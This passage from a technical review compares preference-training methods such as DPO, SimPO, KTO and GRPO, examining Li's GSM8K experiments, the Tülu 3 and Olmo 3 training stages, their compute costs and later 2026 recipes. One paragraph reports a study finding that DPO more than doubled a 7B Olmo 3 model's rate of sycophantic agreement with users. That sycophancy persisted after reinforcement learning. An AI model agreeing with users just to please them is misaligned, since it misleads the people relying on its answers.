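Two online methods also did poorly. GSPO scored 9.5 points below DPO at 1.5B, although its score comes from a checkpoint after the first of three passes. CISPO failed completely, with 73–85% of its ratios clipped and a KL divergence that was not a valid number. A numerical fault or an unsuitable setting seems more likely to have caused this failure than a flaw in the loss.

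### Answer format and the reversal at 7B

The main scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Li also reports a flexible score, which extracts a number from the reply even when the format is wrong. For the 7B models, the two scores give different winners:

| Training, 7B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
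| Supervised | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth, and the spread narrows from 9.4 points to 4.7. SimPO's rise to the top is therefore mostly due to format. Supervised training drops from first of the five offline methods at 1.5B to last at 7B under either score, so format alone does not explain that part of the reversal.

The difference in training data may explain this result better than the difference in loss. Supervised training taught the models to imitate GSM8K's short human-written solutions, whereas the preference methods trained each model on its own answers. A weak model can gain a lot from human solutions, but a 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from them. This explanation agrees with Lin and Han's result for solutions that another model wrote from scratch.

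At 3B, the format problem obscures almost every other effect. The untrained model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. In the run for which Li gives both figures, supervised training raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO's flexible score was 42.9% and SimPO's was 40.6%, so all three methods lowered the 3B model's flexible score by about 20 points.

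### What else changed with size

Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA to check whether LoRA caused the reversal. Supervised training scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without it, DPO scored 16.0% with it and 14.4% without it, and SimPO scored 6.9% both ways. LoRA alone evidently does not put SimPO ahead, though the test is incomplete because Li could not train the 7B model without LoRA.

The number of training updates may also have differed between model sizes. A DPO run took 13 minutes at 3B and about six hours at 7B, or 28 times as long for a model a little over twice as large. LoRA cannot explain this, because the 3B runs were just as quick with it as without it. Li lists the same settings for both sizes and does not explain the difference. If the 7B runs had more updates, their results reflect longer training as well as a larger model.

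Each 7B score also comes from effectively a single run. Li found that the data shuffler had ignored the seed, so offline runs with different seeds were identical. After fixing this, Li repeated the 1.5B runs with three seeds. The ranking held, but SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, with individual runs between 36.9% and 41.1%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs. SimPO's strict lead of 2.0 points over DPO at 7B is well within the variation that reshuffling the data produced at 1.5B.

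### Twenty versions of DPO

In a separate experiment at 1.5B, Li trained 20 preference losses with five seeds each, counting plain DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO among them. These are the results for eight of them:

| Loss | GSM8K (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 |
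| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 |

With 19 comparisons against DPO at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by this standard. ORPO came closest, with a p-value of 0.013, and SimPO was significantly worse than DPO.

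The test was too weak to support Li's conclusion that changing the loss gains almost nothing. With five seeds and this much variation between them, a variant would have to beat DPO by about six points to pass the corrected threshold. Li says the design could reliably detect differences of one point, which does not fit the reported standard deviations. The test could easily have missed a real four-point gain, which would matter to most developers.

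For 12 of the 20 loss functions, the final training loss was exactly the same with every seed, which Li attributes to the shuffling fault. Identical training should give identical accuracy, yet the results table shows some variation for every method, and it is unclear what that variation measures.

Li sees no pattern among the families of losses, noting that those without a reference model include both the best and the worst. But among the four listed as reference-free, ORPO and CPO, which include a term for imitating the better answer, both finished above DPO, while SimPO and its generalisation AlphaPO, which have no such term, came last. DPO-Positive, which penalises any fall in the better answer's probability, came second overall. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues removed the reference model from InfoNCA and NCA, adding ordinary fine-tuning recovered much of the lost quality. This pattern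 was noticed after the fact in a handful of losses, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that training needs something to keep the probability of correct answers from falling.

### Shared settings and paired data

Using the same settings for every loss does not guarantee a fair comparison. Li's shared learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may suit some combinations of loss and model size much better than others. DPO is sensitive to its learning rate, as the sweep on Qwen3 4B showed, and KTO may need a higher one. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) searches a separate range of learning rates and β values for each model.

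The coefficient β causes a more specific problem for SimPO. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so to reach the margin, the better answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the worse one's by γ/β, or 5. Its tokens would then have to be about 148 times as probable on average. Few pairs of answers to a school mathematics problem could meet that target, so SimPO keeps pushing them apart at almost full strength, with no reference model to limit the change. As expected, SimPO's loss stayed high and its validation loss stayed flat in Li's 0.5B runs. Its poor scores on small models may be due more to these two settings than to the method itself.

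Li trained KTO on answers taken from the same pairs as DPO, so its results do not test unpaired data. KTO scored 2.1 points higher than DPO in the three-seed comparison at 1.5B and 3.6 points lower at 7B. oxRL implements NCA as one of its 51 algorithms, but Li did not include it in the 20-loss experiment.

### Why the differences vanished on MATH

Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on the harder problems in MATH:

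| Training on GSM8K | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 |

The spread in scores shrinks from 19.3 points to 0.54, and SGRPO falls from first to fourth. The standard error of a single score on 5,000 problems is about 0.6 points, so the new order is not meaningful, but the near-tie needs explaining.

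Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, and that format accounts for much of the difference there. The average over three general benchmarks supports the first conclusion, since every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. SimPO's results are especially strong evidence for the role of format, because it trailed SGRPO by 19 points on GSM8K but matched it on MATH. A loss of mathematical ability that large should have shown up on both.

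However, none of these models trained on MATH problems. The experiment shows that after about 150 updates on school word problems, the methods did about equally well on harder ones. They might still differ if trained on the harder problems, and the gap between offline and online training in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment suggests they would.

The same limits apply to Li's ranking of design choices, which puts the effect of model size at about 50 points, the choice between online and offline training at 9, and the loss function at 1. The 9-point figure comes from one online method at one model size. The 1-point figure excludes SimPO, which scored more than 11 points below DPO in the 20-loss experiment. The ranking describes these runs on GSM8K and is a poor guide to other settings.

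### A larger benchmark at one size

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of shared settings by tuning each method separately. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, all on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each algorithm, they tried three learning rates, three KL penalty strengths and three values of a setting specific to that method.

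The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful, harmless conversations, so no program checked the answers. DPO collected new preferences during training, which makes it an online method here. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the trained model's answer to that of the supervised model it started from:

| Method | Summaries (%) | Conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
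| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about three points, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70%. GRPO, REINFORCE and online DPO are therefore hard to rank. This fits the results on mathematics, where DPO matched GRPO once it trained on newly generated answers.

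PPO's low score here may not contradict the earlier studies in which it beat DPO, because in those studies DPO was mostly limited to fixed pairs, and here it was not. The PPO sweep also varied the sampling temperature but not the batch size, and batch size had determined whether PPO succeeded in Xu and colleagues' coding experiments.

After tuning, the ranking of methods still varied by task. IPO tied with DPO on summaries but barely beat the starting model in conversation. For most methods the best learning rate was 10⁻⁷, the lowest value tested, so the sweep may have missed the best settings.

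### Later comparisons with online training

Two studies from 2026 ran controlled comparisons with online training on 4-billion-parameter models. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The offline methods all learned from the same solutions by a stronger model, and the online methods sampled their own:

| Training | 2026 AIME (%) | GSM8K (%) |
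|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 94.0 |
| Supervised | 6.7 | 87.6 |
| GRPO on fixed answers | 6.7 | 87.3 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 94.2 |
| Online GRPO | 20.0 | 93.7 |
| Online DAPO | 16.7 | 93.3 |

On GSM8K, DPO and the two online methods left the model's accuracy where it started, so the test cannot be used to tell which of them improves a model more. The AIME has only 30 problems, and another DPO run in the same study scored 30.0% on it. The clearest result is that imitating another model's solutions hurt the model, which supports the explanation above for why supervised training did poorly at 7B in Li's study.

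DPO used a tenth of the learning rate of the other offline methods because it diverged at higher rates. Using its lower rate for every method would have undermined the comparison. DPO also trained on about 1,800 pairs, while the others trained on about 75,000 answers.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, using a synthetic counting task and three seeds for each method. GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points, depending on the prompts. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds with new answers closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The rest could come from GRPO's more frequent resampling, its use of wrong answers, or both. The study did not include DPO.

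There is less evidence above that size. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared GRPO, supervised training and DPO on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the task was to follow a supplied text even where it contradicts what the model remembers. GRPO helped little, while DPO raised a 7B Qwen model's rate of following the text from 45% to 97% on questions like those in its training data. Before training, the models rarely gave the text's answer, so GRPO had few good samples to reinforce, whereas DPO's pairs supplied them. An offline method can evidently do much better than an online one when the model almost never samples the desired answer.

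Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, used both DPO and GRPO on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but they were studying how to divide training examples between supervised training and the stage after it, not ranking the two methods. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, trained 8B and 70B models with reinforcement learning and then DPO, rather than comparing the two. For mathematics at 7B or above, Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment is therefore still the closest to the comparison missing from Li's study, though it covers only one model size and omits KTO, IPO and SimPO.

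## Open models trained with DPO first and reinforcement learning second

Several developers have trained open models with both DPO and reinforcement learning. A published recipe shows which stages the developers chose, but the model might have done as well without one of them. To measure what a stage contributes, they have to run an ablation, repeating the training with that stage removed or replaced.

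### Tülu 3

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described an early version of the combined recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024). It trained Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and precise instructions for which a program can check the responses.

For the DPO stage, GPT-4o rated four models' answers to each prompt, and Ai2 paired the best with a random lower-rated one, as Zephyr's developers had done with UltraFeedback. The labels were therefore a judge's opinions, even on mathematics. The table gives scores after each stage:

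| Model and test | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B, average of 12 tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405B, average of 10 tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in average scores, but more than half of its gain at 70B came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.3 to 49.6. On MATH, DPO raised the 70B model's score but lowered that of the 405B model, which then gained 7.4 points from reinforcement learning.

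Ai2 also compared losses on UltraFeedback, starting from an early supervised model that averaged 55.7. SimPO reached at most 52.9, ordinary DPO 55.2 and PPO 55.5. Only a length-normalised version of DPO beat the starting model, and its scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings. Ai2 tried six settings for this version and only one for ordinary DPO, so the ranking may partly reflect the extra tuning.

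Length normalisation divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens in the answer:

L = −log σ( r̂⁺/|y⁺| − r̂⁻/|y⁻| )

With length normalization, a long rejected answer no longer gets a larger gradient just because it has more tokens. In standard DPO, that larger gradient was one way the chosen answer's probability could fall. Ai2 set β to 5, so a gap of 1 inside the sigmoid means the chosen answer's tokens have become about 22% more probable on average, relative to the rejected answer's.

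### How Ai2 built the pairs for Olmo 3

Ai2 released the Olmo 3 models in November 2025. The Think versions, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, write out long reasoning before they answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three training stages as in Tülu 3, beginning with supervised training on about 2.3 million examples.

Few open models could write suitable reasoning, so ranking answers from a large pool of models was no longer practical. Instead, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer to each prompt and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. This follows delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either.

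The method produces a pair for every prompt, including those that a single model would always fail or always solve. However, both answers in each Olmo 3 pair are off-policy, and the label depends on which model wrote the answer, not on whether it is correct, so a pair may contain two right answers to an easy problem or two wrong answers to a hard one. Only about a fifth of the 200,000 prompts concerned mathematics or code.

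Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the rejected answers were necessary by fine-tuning a 7B development model on the chosen answers alone. The averages cover ten benchmarks:

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| More fine-tuning, on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen answers lowered every score, but using DPO to contrast the same answers with worse ones raised the average. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers were no longer worth imitating because they were weaker than those in the earlier supervised data. However, the two losses differ in more than their use of rejected answers, because DPO also uses a reference model to limit how far the policy moves.

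In Lin and Han's experiment, training on chosen answers that another model wrote from scratch reduced accuracy even with a contrastive loss. The rejected answers were the trained model's own, so the pairs also differed in style. In each Olmo 3 pair, both answers came from the same family of models, so much of their shared style may cancel out in the comparison. This could explain the different result, but nobody has tested it.

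Another ablation on the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, supports the emphasis on contrast. Updating the Tülu 3 method with stronger models and a newer judge gave an average of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the older data. Always including answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and rejecting the worst answer instead of a random one raised it to 57.4.

The gains from delta learning vary. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used various pairs of models to write the two answers. The average change in benchmark scores across those pairs ranged from −0.1 to +0.8 points. The lowest figure came from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which is far weaker at mathematics than the Olmo 3 Think models.

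### What each stage of Olmo 3 added

The table below shows the final models' scores after each stage. OMEGA contains mathematics problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions. The last column shows scores for Olmo 3.1, for which Ai2 extended the 32B model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Test | 7B, supervised | 7B, DPO | 7B, RL | 32B, supervised | 32B, DPO | 32B, RL | 32B, longer RL |
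|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
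| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced nearly all the gain on LiveCodeBench, but it lowered scores on IFEval, where all the gain came from reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, DPO added more than the first reinforcement learning run at both sizes, but the longer run added another 5.6 points at 32B. Performance was still improving when Ai2 ran out of compute, so the relative size of the gains from DPO and reinforcement learning depends on when training stopped.

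Reinforcement learning contributed much more to the 32B Instruct model. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 with DPO, then to 57.9 with reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME scores increase with response length, so part of this gain may come from longer answers.

The Think models' reinforcement learning used a modified GRPO, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Like DAPO, it kept sampling until each batch was full of groups whose answers did not all earn the same reward. Ai2 updated the generating models' weights partway through answers, so a single answer could come from several versions of the policy and not be fully on-policy. This made training up to four times faster without reducing accuracy, which fits the evidence from semi-online DPO that training on answers from a slightly older policy does little harm.

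### Starting reinforcement learning with and without DPO

The stage-by-stage scores cannot show whether DPO was necessary, because reinforcement learning might have produced the same gains by itself. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the supervised and the DPO versions of the 7B Think model:

| Stages | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | GPQA | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
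|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 45.8 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| Supervised, DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| Supervised, RL | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 42.7 | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| Supervised, DPO, RL | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 50.2 | 82.3 | 74.1 |

The model trained with all three stages scored 2.2 points higher than the one that skipped DPO. A third of that lead comes from GPQA, a set of science questions on which scores vary more between repeated evaluations than on any other test in the suite. Without GPQA, the lead is 1.6 points. The scores come from one run of each model, so the advantage is plausible but not precisely measured.

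Ettinger and colleagues also state that reinforcement learning yields greater improvements after DPO. The averages do not support this, since reinforcement learning added 1.8 points to the supervised model and 1.4 to the DPO model. The DPO model's final average was higher because it had a higher average before reinforcement learning.

The DPO model's advantage over the supervised model depended on the task. Reinforcement learning did not improve AlpacaEval 2 scores, and the DPO model kept its lead there throughout. On OMEGA, both models ended at about the same score, and on AIME 2025 the supervised model nearly caught up. Skipping DPO may therefore lower scores only slightly on some of the mathematics that reinforcement learning targets directly.

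DPO alone also scored slightly higher on average than reinforcement learning alone, with its clearest leads on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. This result is unusual for fixed, off-policy pairs, but it is not a fair comparison of the losses because the training data differed. The DPO pairs contained answers from a stronger 32B model, while reinforcement learning had only the 7B model's own answers and their scores. The experiment also did not include NCA or KTO, so it does not show that DPO is the best loss for these pairs.

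One reason to expect DPO to help is that it increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once, which gives GRPO more mixed groups. On AIME, the DPO model stayed ahead of the supervised model even when each had 32 attempts per problem. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, DPO on the model's own answers mainly made it more consistent. Olmo 3's pairs came from other models, which may be why the model could learn something new from them.

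A model that scores lower after DPO can still end up better after reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, Ai2 limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in its chat data. This lowered scores after DPO, especially on mathematics, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that at 7B, shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

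DPO can also introduce problems that later reinforcement learning does not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a 7B Olmo 3 model trained on the Instruct preference data. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing to please the user) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Delta-learning pairs produced a higher rate than pairs that GPT had judged.

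### What the stages cost

DPO was by far the cheaper of the two stages for the 32B Think model. The table converts the reported times into GPU-hours and prices them at Ai2's figure of $2 per hour for an H100:

| Training | Time and hardware | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO run | Up to 18 hours on 64 GPUs | Up to 1,200 | Up to $2,300 |
| First reinforcement learning run | About 5 days on 224 GPUs | 27,000 | $54,000 |
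| Extension for Olmo 3.1 | 21 days on 224 GPUs | 113,000 | $226,000 |

The DPO figure leaves out the compute used to generate the pairs and to try several learning rates. Even so, a developer could do many DPO runs with the compute used for the first reinforcement learning run. Ai2 lost at least a day of that run to instability. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. Ai2 used about five times as much compute for generation as for training at 32B, and about 14 times as much at 7B.

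DPO for Tülu 3 took similarly little compute, at 10 hours on eight H100s for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70B model. Even a gain of one or two points would make adding DPO worthwhile.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the recipes of 2026

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, did not use a DPO stage. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), they began with a small amount of supervised training on long reasoning, ran large-scale reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then ran reinforcement learning again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the first supervised set had only thousands of examples, and that reinforcement learning without it made the model mix languages and get stuck in repetitive loops.

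R1's second round of fine-tuning used selected answers without pairing them with worse ones. R1 therefore shows that a strong reasoning model can be trained without DPO or any other offline comparison of good and bad answers. DPO might still have improved the model or reduced the amount of reinforcement learning it needed. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), R1 established supervised training followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

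Several 2026 recipes follow that order and leave preference training until the end. Neither of the two described here lists DPO. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists supervised training and four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three use almost entirely problems that a program can check, and the last is a short stage for chat and behaviour. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages, starting with supervised training, followed by six stages for reasoning, coding, instructions and agents, and ending with reinforcement learning from human feedback to shape open-ended answers that no program can reliably check.

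Mistral kept DPO but moved it to the end of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes reasoning models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained first with supervised training, then GRPO, then online DPO. The GRPO stage started with mathematics, code and visual reasoning, then moved to general prompts, for which a language model graded the answers against a list of criteria.

For the DPO stage, the current policy generated two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimated the probability that each was better. The loss used these probabilities as soft labels. Mistral gave the reward model only the final answers, without the reasoning text, and automatically marked any answer stuck in a loop as the worse one.

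Mistral added the online DPO stage because its reasoning models were weaker in conversation. The stage clearly improved the 8B and 14B models on chat benchmarks. The 3B model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but people preferred it in internal tests. Mistral compared the models before and after DPO, which provides evidence that the stage helps with chat, but the comparison does not cover mathematics or code.

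Apertus 1.5's developers also ran DPO after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 used DPO for a different purpose, to improve reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and Mistral did not test running DPO first. The later recipes are therefore weak evidence against running DPO first.
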